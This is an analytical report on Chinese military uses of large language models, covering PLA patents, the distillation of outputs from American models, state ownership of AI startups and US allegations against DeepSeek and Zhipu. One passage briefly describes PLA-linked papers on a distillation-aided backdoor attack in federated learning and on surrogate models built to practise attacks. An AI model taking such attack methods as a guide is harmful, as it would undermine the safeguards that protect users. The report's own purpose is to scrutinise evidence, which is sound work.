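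The Norinco institute describes the most ambitious plan, in a Chinese patent granted in May 2025. The institute would gather intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, public sources and technical data on weapons, and sort it into nine datasets. Military specialists would check and update the training examples. It would then fine-tune a military version of ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and give users ready-made prompts that specify the model's role and the kind of report to write.

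A patent does not require a working product, however, and the difficult part of this plan is the data. In 2023, AMS researchers complained that they had too little suitable text to train a model for defence intelligence, partly because state secrets are hard to use for this purpose. The Norinco application assumes a supply of such material.

Naming a model in a patent also does not prove that the inventors used it. The AMS Systems Engineering Institute lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow among the models in its patent, but Google DeepMind never released them to the public. The inventors probably wanted the patent to cover as many models as possible, as patent lawyers commonly advise. The satellite application has OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used an OpenAI product. The War Research Institute's application is better evidence of use, because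 it specifies OpenAI's "GPT-3.5 Turbo interface" as part of its method for fine-tuning another model. Haver concludes that the PLA and the defence industry have "very likely" used OpenAI's models to make intelligence tools, which is plausible, though her evidence for Llama is stronger.

Haver also profiles two contractors. DataExa advertises a "Tianji military large model" with more than 70 military applications, and a 2023 promotional video shows the company's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM. TRS, a software company, based its own model on a DeepSeek model in 2024 and made a version for analysing public information. Its annual report names the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology as customers for that version. This is stronger evidence that the military uses such a model than any of the patents, because a company risks more by inventing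 a customer in its annual report than by overselling a product in a video. Haver does not test either company's technical claims and advises readers to be sceptical of sellers who have reason to exaggerate.

### The Reuters and Jamestown review of 2026

At the end of July 2026, Reuters published a report by Baptista that Chinese military researchers were training their own systems on the outputs of American models. The report draws on more than 80 academic papers and patents, according to the version carried by NDTV. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had written about ChatBIT in 2024, analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the research with Reuters before publication. Reuters "verified the academic literature" and found about two dozen more cases with military links. Cheung published an article, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), at about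 the same time.

Neither of them explains which databases they searched or what search terms they used. Reuters doesn't specify what it verified. It may have confirmed that the papers exist, that the authors work where they say they do, or that the papers support Cheung's reading. Cheung cites fifteen Chinese works in his article, so an outside reader can check only a minority of the 60.

The total of 80 covers documents about distillation of any kind, and Reuters does not say how many involved an American model as the teacher. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, for example, used distillation in 2024 to fit an image-processing model onto a drone, so that the drone could keep navigating and help choose targets after losing contact with its operators. AMS researchers used it to fit a target-recognition model onto battlefield hardware for a simulated operation at sea.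 These two projects are more obviously military than anything in the report that involves OpenAI or Anthropic, but Reuters names no American teacher for either. Cheung writes that most of the distillation research for policing and surveillance seems to have used Chinese models as teachers.

Only a few of the published examples name both an American model and a Chinese institution with military or security links. PLA Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial data. They trained a classifier on it, a small program that sorts posts into categories for monitoring and moderating social media. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question.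 They corrected the weaker answers by hand, then used the answers as training data.

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors its systems for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original. That risk matters less for a classifier that flags social media posts, a task where instructions on making weapons are of little use. Such a classifier could still help the government censor people, which is the stated purpose of "content moderation" here, or close to it.

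Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are "systematically capturing" the reasoning steps of Western models. The Xidian paper fits this description, since its title refers to "chain of thought", the intermediate steps a model generates before it answers. The other two examples do not fit it well, because neither a one-sentence summary of code nor a labelled social media post contains reasoning steps.

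Some of the other papers Cheung cites seem to be about attacking models rather than copying them. He presents one, from the University of Science and Technology of China, as a case in which hiding a model's origins was an explicit goal. According to his endnote, its subject is a backdoor attack on federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. The researchers used distillation to make a tampered contribution harder for the other parties to spot. That is a real security problem, but it has no evident connection with copying an American model. In another paper, researchers from the Air Force Engineering University and two other PLA bodies distilled several models into a stand-in for a model whose internals they could not see, then practised attacks on the stand-in. Cheung thinks the purpose was to develop better tools for unauthorised distillation,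 but the title suggests that the researchers were using distillation to develop the attack.

Three of the endnotes also appear to be mixed up. The note for the Claude classifier leads to a paper on hidden commands in images shown to military command systems, and the note for a paper on removing watermarks leads to one on sorting text with limited hardware. If that last title belongs to the classifier, the researchers at North University were probably working on sorting text with little data and a weak computer. These mistakes don't undermine the central finding that people in Chinese military institutions have trained models on the outputs of American models, but they make the number of papers an unreliable measure of how often this happens.

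### What a PLA unit could gain from GPT-3.5

Unit 96941's work is the best example to study in detail, because its abstract and an earlier American paper on the same method are both public. Six researchers from the unit, You, Liu and colleagues (2025), published *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. They wanted software that could describe in one sentence what a piece of code does, which helps programmers understand code that somebody else wrote. ChatGPT can do this, but the programmer has to send the code to an outside company. The researchers therefore used sample outputs from GPT-3.5 to train an open model with 350 million parameters, and reported that it was about as good as GPT-3.5 at this one task.

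Their abstract follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of a paper by two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*. The task, the teacher and the size of the student are all the same. Su and McMillan's paper therefore gives a good idea of how the method works:

1. They took about 2.15 million methods (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from public projects written in the Java programming language.
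2. They sent each one to GPT-3.5 and asked for a one-sentence description.
3. They threw out about 20,000 replies that were empty or not in English.
4. They trained a small model on the remaining pairs, so that when it saw a piece of code it would produce a sentence like GPT-3.5's.
5. The finished model could run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and no connection to the internet.

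What the small model gains is mainly the training data. If a programmer could write one description a minute, 2.15 million of them would take about 18 years of full-time work. The machine's descriptions were also better than the existing ones. Su and McMillan had 15 people compare GPT-3.5's sentences with those of the original programmers for 450 methods, and the judges preferred GPT-3.5 in 80 percent of the comparisons. (Its sentences were more than twice as long on average, and the judges did rate the programmers' sentences as more concise.)

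A student model does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities. GPT-3.5 fairly accurately summarised a Java method that runs a simulation and reports an error if the requested end time has already passed. A model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries produced a sentence of similar length and style, but it wrongly stated that the error occurs when the requested time "is not found". Su and McMillan also caution that a small model can match a large one only by specialising. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the PLA unit's model, which presumably could not translate a document or plan an operation.

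Reuters reported that the unit had used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code". That would defeat the purpose of the method, which is to keep private code away from OpenAI. Su and McMillan sent OpenAI only public code, and a military programmer would show private code to the small model afterwards, on an isolated network. In their abstract, You and colleagues do not mention military code. They may have sent some to OpenAI anyway, but it seems more likely that Reuters treated the two steps as one.

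The unit may not have needed an OpenAI account. Su and McMillan released their code and all of GPT-3.5's replies so that other researchers could repeat the work. If the PLA researchers used this public dataset, OpenAI could not have detected or stopped them. They may also have used the American student model, which is the same size (350 million parameters). In that case, a university in Indiana would have largely built what Reuters calls a "domestic model". The abstract does not settle either question.

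Accounts of the unit itself also differ. Reuters describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA assigns that service the unit numbers beginning with 96. A few days later, SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, went further than both and called it "the main cyberwarfare group" in the PLA.

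The result probably had modest military value, and by 2025 distillation was no longer the obvious choice. The PLA could download a much larger open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, run it on an isolated network, and have it summarise code without distillation. Distillation remains useful where a large model won't fit, for example on a drone. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distillation moves "selected capabilities" into a cheaper system under local control and does not make the owner independent of frontier models.

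PLA researchers also worry about distillation by others. In January 2026, a group at the Army Engineering University published a paper on ways to stop outsiders from copying a model through its public answers.

### Vehicles, drones and a frigate

Demonstrations show the public hardware, but usually not the software that matters. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. The Japan Times reported that it was "powered by DeepSeek" and that Communist Party officials had promoted it in press statements. The speed and autonomy are claims by the manufacturer and its supporters unless an independent observer watches the vehicle drive.

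DeepSeek's role is also uncertain. A vehicle at that speed has to react to its sensors within a fraction of a second, and engineers normally use small, specialised networks for this. A large language model would be better suited to interpreting a spoken order or planning a route. "Powered by DeepSeek" could mean that the model controls the driving or that it interprets orders and plans routes. The second is much easier to build, and neither would have required the company's help.

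In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test by a PLA institution in which one soldier supervised some 200 drones at once. Military Times reported the test from the broadcast, so outsiders saw only what state television chose to show. Entertainment companies fly far more drones than that from a single computer, along preprogrammed routes. It is harder to build a swarm that can divide up its targets, cope with jamming and carry on after losing some of its drones. Viewers cannot tell from the footage how much of this the drones did themselves, or how many attempts the institution made before the one on television.

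The claim about the frigate *Qinzhou* comes through more intermediaries. On 30 March 2026, an official Chinese military website described an AI algorithm meant to cover the ship's blind spots during air defence. It cited a state media report and unnamed experts, who called the ship a "major leap in integrated combat capability". Military Times then reported what the website had written. The navy commissioned the frigate in 2025 and has sent it on a combat drill in the South China Sea, but no outsider has reported watching the algorithm work. According to Military Times, the navy is still adding it.

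Foreign journalists had a closer view of the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, which marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War. A Reuters picture shows YJ-18C cruise missiles passing a soldier. It is independent evidence that the PLA has these missiles, or convincing models of them, but it doesn't show what software guides them. AsiaOne later put the picture at the top of *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), its copy of the Reuters story on distillation, although none of the research in the story concerns cruise missiles.

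Chen Yi-fan, who teaches international relations at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Military Times that China may already lead the United States in AI for drone swarms. He pointed to the drone carriers China has in service. Being able to launch many drones from a carrier is an advantage in itself, but it doesn't show how good the drones' software is.

### Doubts in the military's own journals

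PLA authors write about the weaknesses of AI more openly than state media coverage suggests. The ChatBIT team warned that language models invent facts too often for direct use in analysing public information. In February 2024, researchers at the AMS information centre predicted large gains from putting a system like ChatGPT into command and control, but warned in the same article that its limits could have catastrophic consequences. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopedias. Its authors argued that the models provide information from their training data, but a commander needs to know what the enemy is doing today.

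Chinese military researchers have repeatedly raised concerns about data. The AMS researchers who complained in 2023 about the lack of training text also feared that a rival could use generative AI to plant fake technical documents for Chinese analysts to find. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology made a similar point about deepfakes in 2024. If such fakes become common, the public information that these tools are supposed to process will become less reliable. The AMS group recommended introducing the technology gradually and checking how well it worked.

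Sam Bresnick of CSET found similar doubts in 2024, when he reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The Chinese defence experts he read thought technical problems could prevent the PLA from making full use of military AI. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua University, told Military Times in 2026 that the open Chinese literature is "frank" about China's inability to close the overall gap with the United States for now. One reason, she said, is that the PLA has far less data from real operations than the American military, which has fought abroad for decades. The other is that AI works best, in her view, when junior commanders can act on its output quickly, but the PLA is used to making decisions at the top.

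The PLA wants AI advisers partly because it lacks combat experience, but that also leaves it with little data for training them or judging their advice. Simulations can fill part of the gap, though they contain their designers' assumptions about war.

Political control makes this harder. Bresnick told Military Times that the government fears information that might contradict Xi Jinping or party doctrine. Researchers at a police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A Chinese model trained to follow the party line would avoid this problem but might give commanders the answers the party wants. Haver makes this point about intelligence analysts and leaves open whether generative AI will improve or worsen their work.

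These doubts deserve more weight than the boasts, because researchers gain little prestige by saying their own side is behind. But a researcher who writes that the PLA lacks specialised models and good military data is also making a case for funding. The AMS information centre, which published several of the warnings about general-purpose models, also built ChatBIT and applied for a patent on a specialised model to fix the problem.

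### Who publishes, and what stays secret

Chinese researchers, like researchers elsewhere, advance their careers by publishing papers and obtaining patents. This encourages them to apply fashionable techniques to military problems and report good results. Journals rarely require proof that soldiers have used the system. Unit 96941's paper closely resembles an American one, and these incentives may explain it as much as a military need does.

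The public evidence also comes from fewer people than one would expect from the number of documents. Geng Guotong of the AMS information centre worked on ChatBIT, led another 2024 paper on AI and intelligence research, and is the first inventor listed on the December 2024 patent. On the American side, Cheung wrote or co-wrote Jamestown's articles on Llama, DeepSeek tenders and distillation, and was a main source for the Reuters stories on ChatBIT and distillation. He may well be right on most points, but these reports do not independently confirm one another. Haver's study is the most independent of the reports, but she also cites Reuters and Cheung on ChatBIT.

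Cheung argues that the papers show a "floor" for Chinese capabilities, not a ceiling, because one or two years usually pass between an experiment and its publication. The papers of 2024 to 2026 therefore describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024, and researchers may since have moved on to much better ones. He is right about the delay, but a paper sets a floor only if its claims are true, and hardly anyone outside China has tested these systems. A paper could overstate what its researchers can do even if the PLA is keeping something better secret.

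In 2024, researchers at the PLA's leading institutes were adapting Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which would be an odd choice if they had a frontier model of their own. This is some evidence against the existence of such a model at the time. But armed forces divide secret work into compartments, and the people running a secret programme would have little need to tell staff at an information research centre who are free to publish in open journals.

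## State money, military contacts and official claims of control

Tenders and papers show military demand for Chinese commercial models, but reveal little about how the state deals with the companies that train those models. The public evidence on those dealings consists mainly of funding announcements, accusations by American officials, and company filings, which are the easiest of the three to check.

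### Who owns the leading startups

The most detailed account of ownership is WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined the share registers of five startups that compete with larger groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance. It traced each shareholder to its ultimate owners and calculated their stakes by multiplying the percentages held at each step. If a city owns half of a fund that owns 10 percent of a startup, the city's share of the startup is 5 percent.

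| Company | Founded | Founders' position | State holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28%, a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| StepFun | 2023 | new share register pending | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; size unknown |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie holds 22.7% of the shares, but had 72.1% of the votes at listing | no figure given |
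| Zhipu | 2019 | eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

None of the five began as a state-owned company. Liang funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund, and when he took outside money in June 2026, the commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting shares and a five-year ban on selling them. The national AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights. Its 0.28 percent stake is too small to outvote Liang, but small state stakes in China have sometimes brought more influence than their size suggests. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

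Moonshot has the largest measured state holding, but the state holds it through investment funds, and none of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body. The largest part, 7.4 percent of the company, belongs to the national social security fund. Smaller parts belong to bodies such as Shenzhen's finance bureau (2.7 percent) and the Yangzhou city government (1 percent). Pension managers and city treasuries that invest in a venture fund usually let the fund's managers choose and oversee the companies. The party could tell all eighteen state investors to act together, but Yang would still own more than half of the shares.

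The Chinese filings behind these figures cover only the operating company inside China, but many startups also have a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands, where foreign investors hold their shares. WireScreen counts stakes held by state-owned enterprises (4.5 percent of Moonshot) and state "guidance funds" (3.6 percent) separately from the 18.1 percent. It also warns that ownership and control can differ because of board seats or shares held on someone else's behalf.

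Other technology companies are more prominent investors than the state. Tencent has invested in all five startups and Alibaba in three, although both companies train competing models.

### City deals and cheap computing

Zhipu is the best-documented case of state support. In March 2025 it received 500 million yuan, about $69 million, from Huafa Group, a state-owned conglomerate in the southern city of Zhuhai, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. Zhipu had announced a separate 1 billion yuan raise earlier that month. Chinese cities were competing to back promising AI startups, and some wanted commitments in return. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that, under an investment deal with Chengdu, Zhipu agreed to develop a regional model for Sichuan province, called "Zhipu Zhuge", and build a training centre and research facility in the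 city.

In the Chengdu deal, the city government put up money and had the company take on a project it might not otherwise have chosen. That makes the deal a small, public case of state direction rather than just support. But the project was a regional model and some local facilities, which a city government that wants a technology industry has obvious reasons to ask for.

OpenAI claimed in June 2025 that Zhipu had more than $1.4 billion in state investment, as Kitco (2025) reported. This is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's valuation and ownership. Investors valued Zhipu at 20 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, in July 2024, so $1.4 billion at that price would have bought half the company. Government bodies and Tsinghua together hold 8.4 percent. OpenAI may have included state-owned companies such as Huafa, or counted the full value of any funding round that a state fund joined. OpenAI also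 competes with Zhipu, which is another reason its figure is hard to rely on without a breakdown.

National totals are larger still but reveal less about how much particular companies received. Stanford researchers estimate that Chinese government funds put about $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That averages less than $8 billion a year, and three of the five startups in the table did not exist until 2023, so nearly all of this money must have gone to other firms. Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's government funding for AI was likely higher than US federal and state funding, but that private investment was far larger in the United States.

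Some cities also issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill at a data centre, and the state is promoting the construction of data centres. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider, cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider calls the PLA a "central beneficiary". Its evidence is that 88 of the 856 organisations involved, about one in ten, have ties to the PLA, to the defence industry or to organisations under US sanctions. Organisations under US sanctions need not be military, and a military supplier's involvement in building a data centre doesn't show who uses the chips.

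The House committees that investigated Chinese open-weight models in 2026 devoted an annex of their report to state support. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China claim that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. This is plausible for Zhipu, and for StepFun since Shanghai's investors joined, but it fits DeepSeek poorly because DeepSeek has hedge-fund money and only a tiny state shareholding.

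The chairmen also write that the State Council, China's cabinet, has "explicitly directed" the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. This direction is general and applies to the whole industry. It is hard to tell how much the companies needed it, since MiniMax and StepFun might have followed DeepSeek's example anyway.

### Models from state laboratories

The government's own laboratories would be an obvious place for it to train a frontier model. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, came close to the frontier in 2021, when it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each word, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu, the company that produced the successors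 to his models.

State laboratories have since tended to build on the companies' work. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific research. Its researchers started with a Qwen language model already trained by Alibaba, a private company. They joined it to their own image-processing network and trained the combination on a further five trillion tokens, half of them from scientific material. This training went well beyond what the military researchers did with Llama. The laboratory's researchers reported that Intern-S1 beat other open models on scientific tasks.

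China Telecom, a state-owned enterprise, is a better example of state development from scratch. In September 2024 it announced that it had trained a 115-billion-parameter language model on Chinese chips and was training another with a trillion parameters. So a state-controlled organisation can train large models, but size is a poor guide to ability. Neither China Telecom nor any of the state laboratories is as well regarded as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot by people who choose models for their work.

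This evidence is weaker than a direct test of all these models on the same tasks, and it covers only models that have been released or announced. Still, if a state laboratory had a better base model that it was free to use, its researchers would have had little reason to start from Qwen.

### The anonymous claim about DeepSeek

In June 2025, an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to China's military and intelligence operations. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models. If that is right, DeepSeek has a working relationship with the military, which downloads of its models by PLA units would not prove.

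One of the official's two pieces of evidence was that PLA procurement records mention DeepSeek more than 150 times, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). Like the tenders that researchers have studied, these mentions show demand for the model but don't show whether the company is willing to help.

The US official also alleged that DeepSeek had provided "technology services" to PLA research institutions. Such services could include, for example, adapting a model for a military institute. Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the procurement data. The published accounts give no institution, contract or date for the services.

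The same official accused DeepSeek of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around American export controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips and that China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters. According to the Taipei Times (2025) version of the story, officials in Washington were already growing sceptical of DeepSeek's account of its success and suspected that it had exaggerated its abilities and relied heavily on American technology.

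Newspapers around the world reported these allegations, but all of the coverage goes back to one interview with an unnamed official. The official may have had intercepted messages or other secret evidence that would settle the matter. Without seeing it, readers have to rely on the judgement of someone whose government was considering how far to restrict Chinese AI companies.

Six months later, the Pentagon was more cautious. Its annual report on China's military, as summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found that smuggling networks had likely enabled DeepSeek, Huawei and others to obtain American chips for projects with "potential" military significance. This allegation concerns where the chips came from and does not establish that any of the projects had a military customer.

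### The visits to Zhipu

In November 2026, the House committees stated with "moderate confidence" that people tied to a PLA cyber bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing, and that the visits indicated a channel between the two. There were several such visits, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language report on a CNN investigation.

If the committees identified the visitors correctly, the repeated visits are better evidence of a relationship than a PLA tender that names Zhipu's models. They suggest that both sides wanted to talk, whereas a unit can download open weights without visiting anyone.

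It is unclear what they discussed. The visitors might have wanted help with a cyber operation, but they might also have come to recruit staff, inspect the company's own security, see a product demonstration or discuss a licence. The PLA notice of October 2024 for an office network running Zhipu's GLM shows that some units were interested in ordinary software. Only some of these purposes would count as military support by Zhipu, and none would mean that the PLA decides what Zhipu trains. A contract, a named project or an account from someone who attended the meetings would help establish why they came.

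"Moderate confidence" is a term from intelligence agencies, but two committees of politicians used it here, and they are not bound by the rules that intelligence analysts must follow. The committees had classified briefings, so they may have seen good evidence. They also drew on hearings and agency advisories, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

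The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's research aided China's military modernisation. Companies on the list cannot buy American technology without a licence. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Zhipu replied almost two years before the committees published their finding, so its reply does not address the visits.

### What the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon published

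In its March Annual Threat Assessment, which represents the joint view of the American agencies, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and says it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. It adds that China is driving AI adoption "at scale", using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

In a plan published in 2017, the Chinese government set 2030 as the date for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. The American intelligence agencies' passage on AI is only about a page long and contains no claim that China has a secret frontier model or a crash programme to build one. Because the document is unclassified, it might not reveal such a thing even if the agencies knew of it.

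China rejects these assessments in general terms. When the 2025 edition also described China as a leading threat, Liu Pengyu, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. He did not address the evidence on AI.

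The Pentagon says the PLA uses military-civil fusion to "ensure" that companies and universities provide "robust, continuous support" to military research, in a report quoted by DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). This claim is stronger than the report's next sentence, which refers to an "opportunity", but it covers a whole community of companies and universities and does not identify which companies provide the support.

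The U.S. Department of Defense reviewed the military AI that Chinese companies advertised in 2024, including systems at that year's Zhuhai air show, and found that the air-show claims were either "aspirational" or described modest abilities for narrow tasks. Unmanned systems that supposedly navigated and coordinated by themselves generally needed people to pilot them remotely, program their targets in advance or give them extensive instructions. The finding is more credible because the department often has reason to stress Chinese strength.

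American forces buy commercial AI too. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to Google's Gemini models, and announced that Elon Musk's xAI would add Grok. Buying access to Gemini doesn't show that the Pentagon trained it or sets Google's research goals. The same reasoning applies to PLA purchases from Alibaba, although Alibaba would have a harder time refusing to sell.

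The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Despite the name, a listed company need not belong to the army or mainly work for it, because the law behind the list also covers "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can fall into that category because it received certain state research funding or operates in a designated industrial zone. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi, which was made under an older law. The evidence for that listing included an award the state had given Xiaomi's founder for being an outstanding entrepreneur. The Pentagon then took Xiaomi off the list.

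### The claim of a Chinese "Manhattan Project"

The most far-reaching claim is that China has a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. The claim became prominent in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the United States start such a programme.

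The commission's first recommendation that year was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret project that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating the military can assign.

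The recommendation is about what the United States should do. It uses the word "racing" but includes no evidence that anyone in China is pursuing the same goal. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was then also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. Elsewhere in its report, the commission described China's AI plans, investments and companies at length, and that material supports the view that China is competing hard. But the commission did not identify a Chinese Manhattan Project, which would involve, for example, a single goal set at the top, a protected budget and the authority to gather the best scientists in one organisation.

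Many researchers who study Chinese policy think the government has instead been pursuing the widespread use of AI throughout the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, at the time of the 2017 plan, leaders understood AI mainly through specific applications such as speech recognition, surveillance cameras and factory automation, and expected industrial policy to work as it had for 5G networks. This explains where the 2030 target came from, but it does not show what leaders think today, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

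More recent policy points the same way. The government's "AI+" campaign, which began in 2024, is meant to spread AI to every industry. The State Council's August 2025 plan for the campaign calls for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for human-level AI. In *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, 王 interprets the campaign as a way to make up for China's weakness in fundamental breakthroughs. 王 also cites a Chinese count of 360 companies that had released 1,509 large models by July 2025. A government running a Manhattan Project would probably not leave its talent and chips scattered among so many competitors.

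There is real evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Liang has said that DeepSeek is trying to build AGI. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI could have a "lead goose effect", which the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* explains as meaning that other countries would follow China's lead. The Taiwanese study itself describes China as putting the whole nation's strength into AI, partly to win intelligentized wars, and the Pentagon describes a "whole-of-nation drive" for leadership in science and technology.

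These statements suggest that Chinese leaders have some interest in frontier AI, but they fit a broad industrial policy better than a crash programme. The Politburo has called for attention to many technologies, and the whole-of-nation drive that the Pentagon describes also covers biotechnology, quantum technology, semiconductors and energy. Companies such as DeepSeek can aim for AGI while the government mostly encourages factories and hospitals to use existing AI. The government could also decide to pursue AGI itself, and the data centres it is building to support wider use of AI would then be useful for that too.

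### What Chinese law can require

People who believe the state controls Chinese AI companies often point to the law. In a letter about Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, Senator Rick Scott's office claims that when the Chinese Communist Party's demands conflict with US law, these companies "must advance the CCP's goals", whatever the consequences for them.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the law most often cited. Its Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when police or state security officers need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010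 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a mobilisation. These laws could plausibly cover an AI company's customer records, copies of its unreleased weights, its engineers' time and, in a war, whole data centres.

Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law requires of companies. Huawei, which faced similar suspicions over its network equipment, submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law did not oblige it to plant back doors for the government. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that this gave too much weight to the wording of the statutes, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist the party in court. Clarke's argument is more convincing when a company is in a serious dispute with the security services. The government also has plenty of leverage outside the intelligence law, because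 companies need its approval before they offer most chatbots to the public.

China's intelligence law gives the state a standing power to compel companies to help it, but the law does not show whether DeepSeek or Zhipu helped the PLA. It applies equally to a company that has received a hundred requests and to one that has received none. The United States has similar powers. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies put government orders first, and its existence does not prove that a particular company has received such an order. American companies can challenge an order in court, which is a real difference, but it matters only after an order has been issued.

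Article 7 forbids companies to disclose intelligence work, so a company that had handed over its model weights could not legally say so. The lack of a published order is therefore weak evidence that no order exists. It makes sense for an American agency to consider the state's legal power to demand cooperation when deciding whether to send sensitive data to a Chinese company, because that decision depends on what could happen later.

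The best public example of the state directing a leading developer concerns industrial policy. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. If the report is accurate, officials influenced an important decision inside the company, but they did so to help a Chinese chipmaker, and DeepSeek reversed the training decision when it did not work.

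## Could a frontier model be built in secret? Capability tests, chips and electricity

DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips points to evidence that depends less on what companies and governments choose to disclose. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips and the electricity to run them. Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese companies release, which gives an idea of what a secret programme would have to beat.

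### How far the released models trail

Testers usually express the capability gap in months. They give a Chinese model a set of tasks, look for an American model that did about as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

Many of the published figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside the American standards agency NIST. Its job includes assessing what it calls "adversary AI systems". When it tested DeepSeek's V3.1 in 2025, the best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, released in spring 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the questions. DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly level with the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it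 closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The exception was mathematics, where V4 nearly matched the best American models.

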